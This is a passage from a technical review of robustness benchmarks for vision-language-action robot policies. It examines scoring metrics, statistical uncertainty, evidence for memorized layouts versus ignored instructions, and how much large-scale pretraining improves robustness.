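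These distortions arise because OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate varies so much, from 3.6% under pose noise to 41.1% when the robot's base moves. Dividing by it makes one extra failure under pose noise count eleven times as much as one after a base shift. In ImageNet-C, AlexNet's error rates all lie between 56.5% and 92.3%, so the same division makes an extra error under one corruption count at most about 1.6 times as much as under another.

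The choice of reference can also change which model looks more robust, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". On LIBERO-RIG, X-VLA scores 134 with OpenVLA-OFT as the reference, and OpenVLA-OFT scores 196 with X-VLA as the reference, so each model looks worse than the other when the other is the reference. A ratio can grow without limit but can't fall below zero, so the axes where the reference is unusually strong dominate the average. With X-VLA as the reference, the rotated action frame has a ratio of 10.2 and accounts for nearly half of the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the eleven ratios and takes the eleventh root, avoids the contradiction. It gives X-VLA 94 against OpenVLA-OFT and OpenVLA-OFT 107 against X-VLA, so X-VLA is slightly ahead either way.

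The relative form is far less stable because it divides by the reference's loss. Pose noise lowers X-VLA's success rate by 4.9 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 0.2, a ratio of 24.5. This axis accounts for 64% of X-VLA's total and makes X-VLA look much less robust than NORA, but without it X-VLA looks more robust. The ratio is also sensitive to rounding. OpenVLA-OFT's loss is 0.12 points in the detailed results, which would raise the ratio to about 40. A loss this small may not be real, since NORA's success rate changed by 0.2 points when a wrist camera it doesn't use was moved. If OpenVLA-OFT had done slightly better with the noise than without it, the denominator would have been negative and X-VLA's loss would have improved its score.

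ImageNet-C has a milder version of this problem. AlexNet loses only 17 points to JPEG compression, and switching to the relative form raises the corruption error of SqueezeNet, a small network, from 134 to 229 on that corruption. A robot suite using the relative form would have to exclude axes that barely affect the reference, or choose a reference that loses substantially on every axis.

### Drop and retention can favour a weak policy

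Drop and retention need no reference policy, but they can still disagree with raw success. Chen and colleagues report all of them for LIBERO-MOR:

| Policy | Clean (%) | Perturbed (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
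| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 |

AVA-VLA uses the history of the task to direct its visual attention, and CogACT pairs a vision-language model with a separate network for actions. AVA-VLA leads by one point on clean tasks, but that is only two episodes in 200, too few to justify preferring either policy. Under perturbation, CogACT is clearly better, leading by almost nine points.

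UniVLA has the lowest success rate under perturbation, but its drop is smaller than those of AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Its low clean score limits how far it can drop, as with SmolVLA in LIBERO-MAX. The same limit affects comparisons in Colosseum V2. On the two-armed tasks, visual changes lower success by an average of 29 points for ACT and 10 for π0.5, if Morgan and colleagues' figures are in percentage points. But π0.5's clean success rate is so low that it could hardly have dropped by 29 points.

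Retention accounts for how much a policy can lose, but not for which episodes it solves. For example, a benchmark might have 50 easy and 50 hard starting arrangements, and a perturbation that makes every policy fail the hard ones. A weak policy that solves only the easy arrangements without the perturbation still solves all 50 with it, so its retention is 100%. A strong policy that solves all 100 without the perturbation solves 50 with it, so its retention is 50%, although both policies perform identically under the perturbation.

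This kind of reversal occurs in LIBERO-RIG. When commands are too weak or too strong, NORA retains slightly more of its clean success than Cosmos Policy (92% versus 90%) but fails in more episodes (23% versus 12%). One remedy is to compare two policies only on starts that both solve without perturbation, which is possible whenever a suite gives every policy the same starts.

Raw success avoids rewarding a policy for low clean success, but it mixes skill with robustness, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. They used a retention-based score in their pilot and later switched to raw success, reported beside the clean rate. Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting clean and perturbed success first, with retention as a supplement. Reporting both success rates is especially important for LIBERO-MOR, where the unexplained loss under mild changes may distort every drop and retention figure.

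### The list of perturbations sets the weights

LIBERO-MOR's overall score gives each of its 22 perturbation types the same weight. Ten types are visual, four concern language, three the robot's reported state, three the execution of commands and two the environment. Visual perturbations account for 45% of the weight and environmental ones for 9%, simply because Chen and colleagues included more visual types.

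UniVLA, for example, retains 39.5% of its clean success under the visual perturbations. Its overall retention is 50.2%, so it averages about 59% under the other twelve perturbations. A suite with fewer visual perturbations would have given it a score closer to those of the other policies.

An average over 22 perturbation types can also hide a near-total failure on one of them. OpenVLA-OFT retains only 0.4% of its clean success when the instruction contains irrelevant clauses, compared with about 65% under each of the other three language perturbations. Retaining 65% there too would have raised its overall retention by only about three points. Someone who planned to give a robot wordy instructions would need the separate result for irrelevant clauses.

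LIBERO-RIG weights its eleven axes equally, and three of them concern the scene camera. Merging those three into one would raise X-VLA's average from 71.0% to 77.3% and move it from sixth place to a near-tie for fourth with OpenVLA-OFT and π0, even though the outcome of every episode would stay the same. The perturbation strengths that testers choose also act as hidden weights, since an axis with stronger perturbations lowers the average more.

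The natural weight for a perturbation is how often it occurs. If a robot spends a share w_c of its time in condition c, where its success rate is P_c, its expected success rate is

Σ_c w_c P_c.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, although their mCE score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Chen and colleagues also use equal weights, but they call this a convention and point out that a robot with frequent communication delays would need different weights. An owner who knows roughly how often each fault occurs can compute a more relevant score from the separate results, provided the faults were tested at strengths similar to those the robot encounters.

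### How many independent tests are there?

Eight policies averaged a 76.7% success rate at level 3 of LIBERO-RIG over 168,000 episodes. If every episode were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 76.5% to 76.9%. But episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, because they share the objects and the required motion. Cui and colleagues therefore treat the task as the unit, which gives an interval from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide.

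A standard approximation shows why the difference is so large. If each task has m episodes and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The 168,000 episodes cover only 40 tasks, so m, the number of episodes per task, is 4,200, and a correlation of about 0.03 between episodes of the same task is enough to widen the interval twelvefold. Narrowing it requires more tasks, because running more episodes of the same ones would barely help.

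Cui and colleagues calculate the interval with a bootstrap. They draw ten tasks at random from each suite's ten, allowing repeats, and keep all episodes of each chosen task. They then recompute the average, repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. They warn that ten tasks per suite are few for this method, so even the wider intervals may be too narrow.

The same resampling shows how stable a ranking is. Every policy attempted the same tasks, so each draw has to use the same tasks for all of them. Otherwise one policy might get easier tasks than another. On the Goal suite, π0.5 ranks first in 99% of draws when the policies share tasks, but in only 83% when each policy gets its own draw.

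### When first place is supported

π0.5 has the highest average on all four suites at level 3. For each rival, Cui and colleagues also take the ten differences in success rate, one per task. If the two policies were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. They calculate the average for all 1,024 combinations of signs, check how unusual the observed average is, and correct for the number of rivals:

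| Suite | Draws in which π0.5 ranks first (%) | Rivals that the sign test can't separate from π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100 | none |
| Object | 100 | none |
| Goal | 99 | Cosmos Policy |
| Long | 65 | Cosmos Policy, OFT-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, LingBot-VA |

Cui and colleagues count π0.5's lead as supported on three suites: Spatial, Object and Goal. The evidence is weaker on Goal, where the comparison with Cosmos Policy has a corrected p-value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 is only one of several candidates for first place.

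The leader also changes with perturbation severity. At level 4, Cosmos Policy has the highest average on the Object and Long suites. At level 5, OFT-Plus and π0.5 are about equally likely to rank first on Object. A claim that one policy is the most robust is therefore incomplete without the suite and severity.

The size of a difference is a poor guide to its reliability. At level 3, average success is 19 points lower with a turned scene camera than with the wrong control rate, but the test can't separate the two axes because the gap varies widely between policies and suites. In nine of the 32 combinations, success is no higher with the wrong control rate than with the turned camera. Gain error and pose noise differ by only 2.3 points, but the test separates them because the difference is so consistent.

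LIBERO-MOR has no comparable intervals, and its retention figures have an extra source of error. Each policy's 200 clean episodes provide the denominator for all 66 combinations of perturbation and level, so a lucky set of clean episodes lowers all of that policy's retention figures together. Even if episodes are independent, chance in the clean episodes alone gives OpenVLA-OFT's overall retention of 52.6% a margin of about two points either way. OpenVLA-OFT's lead of 0.3 points over AVA-VLA is therefore too small to be meaningful, as is TBD-VLA's lead of 0.2 points over CogACT.

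None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. LIBERO-RIG tests one released checkpoint of each policy, and training the same design again could produce a checkpoint with different weaknesses.

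## Whether a collapse shows memorization

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the near-zero scores in LIBERO-PRO that success on standard LIBERO comes from "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". This strong conclusion combines two claims. A policy that has memorized action sequences replays a stored motion, whatever the camera shows. One that has memorized layouts may respond closely to the images but still relies on each object being in its usual place. Both would score well on standard LIBERO, and detecting each requires a different test.

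### The missing bottle and the nonsense instruction

Zhou and colleagues make three changes to the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they remove the bottle, the arm still reaches for its usual position and closes the gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picks up the soup. When they replace the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm still fetches the salad dressing along nearly the same path.

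These are example runs, with no count of how often each behaviour occurs. The arm's continued movement when the bottle is gone is also weak evidence of memorization. Every demonstration contains the target and ends with it in the basket, so training by imitation never shows a policy how to stop or refuse. The hand's movement to the bottle's old position is stronger evidence, but either a stored motion or a habit of looking for the bottle there would produce it.

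A fourth test joins two tasks that the policy can do separately, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on. The policy fails the combined task. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of memorized fragments, but the second half also starts with a bowl already on the stove, a scene that the separate demonstrations may never have shown.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from largely the same team, describes the same behaviour but adds that such observations "do not by themselves establish memorization".

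### LIBERO-PRO's results by type of change

The headline figure of 0.0% applies to only some of LIBERO-PRO's changes. The table averages the results of Zhou and colleagues over all 40 tasks, with 50 episodes per task:

| Change | OpenVLA (%) | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 98 | 92 | 96 |
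| Visual surroundings | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Object positions | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| New goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

New object appearances and paraphrases do almost no harm. The paper's introduction nevertheless reports severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrasing, which these results contradict.

π0.5's success rate of 0.38 with moved objects in the Goal suite is an average of extremes. It succeeds in at least 88% of episodes on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. Across all four suites, it never succeeds on 25 of the 40 tasks but reaches 88% or more on seven. It puts the bowl in the drawer 94% of the time but never puts it on the plate. An inability to recognize a bowl can't explain that, so the outcome probably depends on where the objects have moved in each task.

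The scores of zero on new goals are weaker evidence of memorization. The policy has to do a new task in a scene where it has only seen a different task done, and it could fail at that without having memorized anything.

Zhou and colleagues also attribute the stable scores under paraphrases and new object appearances to overfitting, and call this robustness illusory. But if both high and low scores count as signs of memorization, the scores can't test the claim. Testing it requires experiments whose results would differ if the cause were something other than memorization.

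### Why training rewards ignoring the instruction

In Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, the standard training objective is to minimize the average of

−log π(a | v, ℓ),

where a is the demonstrated action, v the images and ℓ the instruction. Information theory gives the price of ignoring ℓ. The best policy that uses only the images has a higher loss than the best policy that uses both, by

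I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the images are known. It can't exceed the right side, which is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the images. If a scene always comes with the same task, the images determine the instruction, the right side is zero, and a policy can ignore language without doing worse in training.

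LIBERO-Goal is the exception, because its ten tasks share one scene. The first image leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task. But once the arm moves toward the stove, the images reveal the task, so even there the instruction matters mostly at the start. Xu and colleagues also point out that a demonstration with hundreds of frames contains hundreds of image-action pairs but only one instruction, so language varies far less than the rest of the data.

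In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. They then named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success check to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often still reached for the original object.

The new-goal tests in LIBERO-PRO are similar, and a different training method does better on them. Xu and colleagues first train the motion-producing part of the network on only images and actions, then add the instruction. When they also fine-tune the vision-language model, success on new goals averages about 28% over the four suites, compared with 1% for π0.5, and reaches 62% on the Spatial suite. So at least some of these tasks are solvable. Their policy also differs from π0.5 in design and pretraining, so the training order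 may not explain the whole improvement.

### Three explanations that predict different failures

A policy could fail LIBERO-PRO's position test because it replays a stored motion, because it uses an object's familiar position as a cue, or because the new images are simply too different from its training data. The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Stored motion | Familiar position as cue | Images too unfamiliar |
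|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the images partway | No loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| Blur the images | No loss | Loss only if the cue becomes unreadable | Large loss |
| Remove the target | Reach for the old place | Reach for the old place | No particular direction |
| Put another object in the target's place | Grasp that object | Grasp that object | No particular direction |

Replaying a stored motion without using the camera images is the easiest form of memorization to rule out. The near-total failures with black or strongly blurred images already count against it. In *LIBERO-VPro*'s tests, delaying or freezing the images from just one camera, while the other stays current, lowers the success rates of six policies from above 90% to between 17% and 35%.

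*LIBERO-Pro2.0* measures the value of fresh images during an episode. After a chosen moment, the policy receives either live images or endless copies of the last one. With S₁ as the success rate when the scene changes at that moment and S₀ as the rate when it doesn't, the measure is

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen).

When the target object moves, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 5.4% of episodes with live images and 0.0% with frozen ones, and G is −46.1 points. The second bracket must therefore be 51.5 points, so live images raise the success rate by about 50 points when nothing changes. The policy depends heavily on current images but benefits very little from them once the object has moved.

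The same paper also tests replay directly. After a change in the scene, it replaces the policy's commands with ones recorded in an undisturbed run. All five policies tested succeed more often with their own commands than with the recorded ones. Replay lowers success from 74% to 50% for π0.5 and from 65% to 24% for OpenVLA-OFT.

There is much stronger evidence that models use an object's familiar position as a cue. When *LIBERO-VPro* adds a distractor that resembles the target in category, colour, shape or use, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 80% to 93% of episodes and π0.5 in 88% to 94%. When the target moves and the distractor takes its usual place, success falls to 4% and 22% respectively. The gripper also touches only the distractor much more often, and unfamiliar images alone would not predict this shift in errors towards the target's usual place. On a real arm, the same change cut π0.5's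 successes from 10 in 10 attempts to one in a pick-and-place task and none in a task of moving an object sideways.

This may also explain why LIBERO-PRO's position test is so hard. Xu and colleagues describe the test as swapping objects, so another object may end up where the target was. π0.5 averages 21% on this test, close to the 22% it scores when a distractor takes the target's place.

*LIBERO-VPro* gives further support by masking the target object in the images, after which the six policies still succeed in 81% to 93% of episodes. Some of these masks cover only a quarter of the object or last for only part of the episode, so the average overstates how well the policies do without seeing it. Masking the gripper or the point of contact lowers success much more, with OpenVLA-OFT falling to 16%. The policies seem to have memorized roughly where the object is and to use the cameras mainly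 to steer the gripper. Random masks in LIBERO-MOR may be so damaging because they can also cover the gripper.

Unfamiliar images remain the better explanation for other collapses. Blur leaves every object in its usual place, so a memorized layout would still be correct, yet π0.5 almost never succeeds under strong blur. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) provides similar evidence for camera changes. It adjusts the network's visual features after a viewpoint shift to resemble those from the original view, and the rest of the policy works again without retraining. This suggests that the shift disrupted the policy's visual processing and left its manipulation skill intact. The recovery isn't evidence against memorized positions, however, because only the camera had moved, and a policy that reaches for familiar places would recover too.

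On this evidence, Zhou and colleagues are largely right about layouts and mostly wrong about action sequences, at least if a stored sequence means one that runs without feedback. It is harder to rule out a subtler form of memorization, in which a policy matches each new image to a similar one from training and copies the action that followed. Such a policy would need live images and could correct small errors, but it would still drift towards the object's old position when the object moved. In practice, this is very close to using position as a cue.

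### Unmoved by large changes, upset by small ones

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces LIBERO-Gen, describes a paradox in which high-scoring policies don't react to changes in meaning but fail under trivial changes to the scene. Reliance on a cue such as the layout explains both results. If a policy identifies its task from the layout, a new instruction has no effect because the layout stays the same. Swapping two objects removes the cue, so the policy can fail even though the task is no harder for a person.

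LIBERO-Gen tests policies within the training distribution, on new combinations, and in new domains. The best policy, π0.5, scores 64.0% on new combinations in the Spatial tests and 21.2% in the Task tests. A policy that could only repeat its demonstrations would not score 64.0% unless the old motions also succeeded on many of the new combinations.

*LIBERO-VPro* tests real changes in the scene separately from ambiguous images. In one condition, a container that is normally open may be closed, or an object may lie in a different pose, so the robot has to act differently. In the other, the true state stays the same but the image shows several states at once, such as a bowl that appears both upright and inverted. The six policies succeed in 37% to 46% of episodes after a real change and 71% to 95% with an ambiguous image. A policy that repeated its usual actions would do well with ambiguous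 images and badly after real changes, so success with an ambiguous image doesn't show that the policy identified the object's true state.

### Do policies ignore their instructions?

Policies lose success when their instructions are reworded, which would not happen if they ignored language. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the results for empty and nonsense instructions, that policies hardly use language. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary paraphrases lower success by 23 to 52 points in all seven policies tested. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues describe policies as largely insensitive to language, yet rewording lowers success by 25 points on average and takes OpenVLA from 76.5% to 26.8%.

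The results for two policies show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Tasks | Policy | Original wording (%) | Changed wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, paraphrase | Goal suite | π0.5 | 97 | 97 |
| LIBERO-Para | Goal suite | π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| LIBERO-Para | Goal suite | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus, rewording | All four suites | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, rewording | Eight tasks from four suites | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 94.6 |
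| LIBERO-MOR, strongest synonym level | All four suites | OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 56.5 |
| LIBERO-MOR, one irrelevant clause | All four suites | OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 0.5 |

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Kim and colleagues use only LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. In the Object suite, the scene identifies the task, so an empty instruction doesn't lower performance. Averaging over suites also makes the effect look smaller. If OpenVLA-OFT lost 33 points on Goal and nothing elsewhere, its average loss over four suites would be about eight points.

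Fei and colleagues ran the empty-instruction test on all four suites and report a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long, which is hard to explain for LIBERO-Goal. A policy without an instruction has to guess among ten tasks there, so it should succeed about 10% of the time. Either the Goal result was actually poor, or something other than the instruction revealed the task, perhaps small regular differences between the starting arrangements.

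The choice of tasks can't explain the difference between the first two rows of the table, since both concern π0.5 on the Goal suite. The checkpoints may differ, but the wording is a more likely cause. LIBERO-Para contains 4,092 paraphrases of 43 types, which vary the words for the action and the object separately. "Turn on the stove" becomes "fire up the stove", "turn on the cooktop" or "the stove is still off". *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that 870 of the paraphrases change only the action, 259 only the object and 2,963 both. Because most of them change both, they are probably harder than the paraphrases in LIBERO-PRO.

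When an instruction is paraphrased, the name of the object matters most. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal alone succeeds in 90.0% of episodes when the paraphrase keeps that name and 41.7% when it uses a synonym. A version trained on all four suites loses about as much, so training on more tasks didn't help. In training, each task comes with one fixed sentence, and a policy needs only enough of it to distinguish ten tasks. The policy may therefore learn another shortcut, one that uses the instruction but relies on a single word such as "stove" and fails when the instruction says "cooktop" instead.

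Indirect requests also reduce the average success rate across policies, from 82.7% when the action wording stays the same to about 48% for questions and hints. Some of that loss is hard to attribute to the policy, because "Is the stove heating up?" could be a request to turn the stove on or just a question.

Kim and colleagues compare the path of the hand in each failed episode with the average path of successful ones. They use dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths that may run at different speeds before measuring the distance between them. If a failed path is farther from the average than any successful one, they count the failure as one of planning. Depending on the policy, 80% to 96% of failures are of this kind, so the arm seldom follows the right path and just misses the grasp. But the distance doesn't show whether the arm did another of the ten tasks or merely wandered. A tester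 could find out by running the success checks for the other nine tasks on the same episodes.

The LIBERO-MOR results need more caution. When Chen and colleagues replace words with synonyms at probabilities of 20%, 50% and 85%, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 61%, 61% and 56.5% of episodes. Those rates are close to its success rate under the benchmark's mildest image changes, so most of the loss probably doesn't come from language. Typing errors have a clearer effect. As the share of corrupted characters rises from 3% to 24%, TBD-VLA's success rate falls from 62% to 24.5%, and π0.5's falls from 71.5% to 57.5%.

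The drop caused by irrelevant clauses can't be part of that general loss. With one clause added and the original instruction intact, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in one episode out of 200 and AVA-VLA in three, while π0.5 still succeeds in 69%. The tests include 50 episodes from the Object suite, where Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did well with no instruction. An extra clause thus seems to do more harm than an empty instruction, which shouldn't happen if the policy either understands the sentence or ignores it.

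The two checkpoints differ, since Chen and colleagues used one trained on all four suites. The text may also affect the network for reasons unrelated to its meaning, for example because the input is longer than any in training. One clause does as much harm as three, which suggests a problem with the format rather than confusion that grows with each clause. Chen and colleagues list instruction formatting among the things to examine. Running the same checkpoint with an empty instruction, and with harmless filler of the same length, would show whether length or content is responsible.

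A single score for language robustness would hide these differences. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran policies on both LIBERO-Para and LIBERO-Plus, and the rankings differed. Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para.

The most direct test of whether the instruction controls the robot is to keep the starting scene fixed and change only the requested task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* includes this test, with ten starting scenes for each LIBERO-Goal task. Each scene is paired with the original instruction, a paraphrase and the instruction for the next task in the list. If the robot performs the next task when told to, its motion depends on the instruction. If it also succeeds with the paraphrase, it doesn't need the exact wording from training.

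## Whether large-scale pretraining makes policies more robust

The evidence shows that large-scale pretraining makes policies more robust to some perturbations but not others, and that the way developers fine-tune a policy afterwards matters at least as much. A policy that reaches for an object's usual place has typically learned to do so from about 50 demonstrations per task. Pretraining on much more varied data should weaken this tendency. For example, a policy trained on bowls in thousands of positions should be less likely to reach for the same place every time.

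### Three kinds of training under one name

People use "pretraining" for three different things:

- Image-text pretraining is what a VLA inherits from its vision-language model (VLM), such as PaliGemma or Qwen3-VL.
- Robot pretraining uses demonstrations from many laboratories and types of robot, such as those in the Open X-Embodiment collection. OpenVLA and π0 both had it before anyone fine-tuned them on LIBERO.
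- Co-training mixes robot demonstrations with image-text tasks in the same training run, so the network keeps practising both. π0.5 learned this way.

Two released policies usually differ in more than one of these factors and in network design, so measuring what pretraining contributes requires a comparison that changes one thing at a time.

### Evidence in favour

Chen et al. and Cui et al. found that π0.5 has the highest average success under perturbation in both LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG. But neither benchmark tests a version of π0.5 without its pretraining. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT also had robot pretraining, yet their average success in LIBERO-RIG is about nine points lower than π0.5's.

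In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues trained ACT from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained policy π0.5 on the same 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by 28.6% on one-armed tasks and 29.1% on two-armed ones, compared with 7.7% and 9.9% for π0.5. The researchers suggest that π0.5 benefits from training on web data and from a much larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters compared with 11 million for ACT's.

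The advantage looks smaller after accounting for clean success. ACT succeeds in 29.2% of clean one-armed episodes and π0.5 in 21.2%. If the reported losses are relative to clean success, both policies succeed in about 20% of one-armed episodes after a visual change, while ACT would still be well ahead on two-armed tasks, at about 32% to 11%. If the losses are in percentage points, π0.5's success rate had less room to fall because it started lower.

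ACT also processed about 17 times as many training examples as π0.5 on the one-armed tasks and 59 times as many on the two-armed ones, calculated as batch size times number of updates. π0.5 may therefore have been undertrained, which would explain its low clean scores. Lighter fine-tuning may also have preserved more of its original visual abilities, so the results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of stopping fine-tuning early.

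π0.5 has no clear advantage when the objects' starting poses vary. This lowers its success by 12.9% on one-armed tasks and 51.4% on two-armed ones, compared with 21.8% and 40.9% for ACT. Paraphrased instructions, which hurt π0.5, change ACT's success by less than 1%, probably because ACT ignores the instruction.

The gap is larger on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for policies trained on clean scenes and tested in randomized ones. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 69.1% to 46.4%, while that of a policy built directly on Qwen3-VL, without robot pretraining, fell from 52.3% to 12.7%. π0.5 therefore kept about two thirds of its success rate and the other policy about a quarter, but the two policies also differ in design and underlying VLM.

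The idea that pretraining protects against visual changes predates these VLAs. Pumacay and colleagues suggested it for distractors in COLOSSEUM, though on very little evidence. Later work on that benchmark used 3D pretraining, and *3D-MVP* (2024) reports much better results than the 2D encoders MVP and R3M. *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) then raised the average success rate under perturbation from 3D-MVP's 35.6% to 47.5%. Both methods use pretraining, so this improvement shows that the choice of pretraining method matters but doesn't measure how much pretraining itself adds.

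### Similar pretraining, different scores

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share their pretraining yet score 15.6% and 69.6% on the released LIBERO-Plus benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scores 55.8%. The new fine-tuning method therefore accounts for about 40 points of the 54-point gap, and the wrist camera for most or all of the rest. Part of the gap reflects a difference in basic task skill rather than robustness, since OpenVLA also scores about 20 points lower on unperturbed tasks.

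Policies built on Qwen3-VL show how much the rest of the design matters. Four studies fine-tuned such policies on standard LIBERO and tested them on LIBERO-Plus: Ma and colleagues; Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLAFlow*; *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026); and Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026), in *TBD-VLA*.

| Work | Size of VLM (parameters) | No robot pretraining (%) | With robot pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
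| Xia and colleagues | 4 billion | 59.9 | 68.8 to 74.9 |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | 4 billion | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 billion | 71.8 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 billion | – | 83.0 |

Robot pretraining helps in both direct comparisons. But policies without it score between 59.9% and 75.0%, a spread as large as the biggest gain from pretraining. Two of them beat OpenVLA-OFT, which had robot pretraining, but those two use a newer VLM.

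Some design choices matter even more for corrupted images. *StableVLA* (2026) compares policies fine-tuned directly from VLMs, without robot pretraining. At the strongest level of image corruption, VLA-Adapter-Pro succeeds in 29.3% of LIBERO-Object episodes and StableVLA in 70.2%, although both exceed 96% on clean images.

The policy with the highest LIBERO-Plus score in this group of papers also had no large-scale robot pretraining. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that this policy, which models how the scene will change as it acts, scored 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5. The paper says the policy was trained on the "official demonstrations", which may or may not have included perturbed scenes.

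### Adding robot data to the same policy

Xia and colleagues ran the most informative controlled test. They connected Qwen3-VL to an action expert, a separate network that produces the motions, and compared three versions of the policy. They pretrained the first two on about 5,000 hours of robot recordings, updating the whole network in one and only the action expert in the other, with Qwen3-VL frozen. The third version skipped robot pretraining. They then fine-tuned all three in the same way on standard LIBERO.

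On clean LIBERO, they score between 97.0% and 97.5%, so the standard test shows almost no benefit from 5,000 hours of data. LIBERO-Plus separates them:

| Change | No robot pretraining (%) | Whole network pretrained (%) | VLM frozen in pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 26.1 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Starting pose | 32.0 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Layout | 70.3 | 86.7 | 78.0 |
| Wording | 71.0 | 75.4 | 86.6 |
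| Image noise | 58.3 | 57.4 | 81.9 |
| Lighting | 88.0 | 91.5 | 94.7 |
| Background | 94.4 | 93.2 | 96.3 |
| Overall | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.9 |

Robot pretraining helps most with new starting poses, but also with moved cameras and changed layouts. This is likely because recordings from many laboratories contain a variety of viewpoints and arm positions that LIBERO's demonstrations lack. Even with pretraining, the policy fails more than half the time when the camera is moved. Pretraining can add little when lighting or backgrounds change, because the policy already handles those changes without robot data.

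Pretraining helps more with changes in wording and image noise when the VLM is frozen. Pretraining the whole network adds four points for wording and none for noise, while pretraining with the VLM frozen adds 16 and 24. However, the fully pretrained version does nine points better than the frozen one on layout, possibly because learning from robot data helps the VLM locate objects precisely.

*Beyond Data Scaling* reports largely similar results. It continues training Qwen3-VL on robot data and image captions, and the policy gains the most robustness to changes in camera, starting pose, noise and layout. The captions may explain why robustness to noise improves here even though the VLM isn't frozen.

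*PLaW-VLA* (2026) finds a smaller benefit. Its two pretraining stages raise the LIBERO-Plus score by 2.8 points but make the policy worse under sensor noise. On standard LIBERO, the pretrained version leads by 3.4 points after 30,000 fine-tuning steps but by only 1.0 after 50,000, so part of the earlier lead comes from faster learning.

Policies can also become more robust without robot pretraining. Xia and colleagues trained a policy to predict features of future camera images, which a separate video model supplied. This raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 59.9% to 66.1%, more than two thirds of the gain from pretraining the whole network on motions alone. Combining robot pretraining, future prediction and written descriptions of the motions gave 74.8%, about the same as freezing the VLM. The combined method did much better than freezing the VLM with new starting poses (74.2%) but worse with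 noise (58.9%).

Robot pretraining can also lower performance, which Xia and colleagues call negative transfer. They tested the same designs in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robot set-ups, after fine-tuning on data from each robot. On the WidowX arm, the fully pretrained version succeeds in 65.9% of episodes, the version without robot pretraining in 59.6% and the frozen version in 54.4%. On the other robot, in scenes matched to its real surroundings, the version without robot pretraining does best at 75.7%, followed by the frozen version at 72.7% and the fully pretrained one at 68.2%. The frozen version, which is the best of the three on LIBERO-Plus, is the worst on WidowX. These results come from single checkpoints, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

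The comparison of 5,000 hours of pretraining data with none also doesn't show how much a larger dataset would add, and it doesn't cover latent faults such as a miscalibrated arm.

### Reaching for the right object and failing to grasp it

A policy might inherit the VLM's ability to recognize an object without learning to handle it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Intention to Execution* with INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks that extends SimplerEnv. They recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object (which they call a correct intention), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task.

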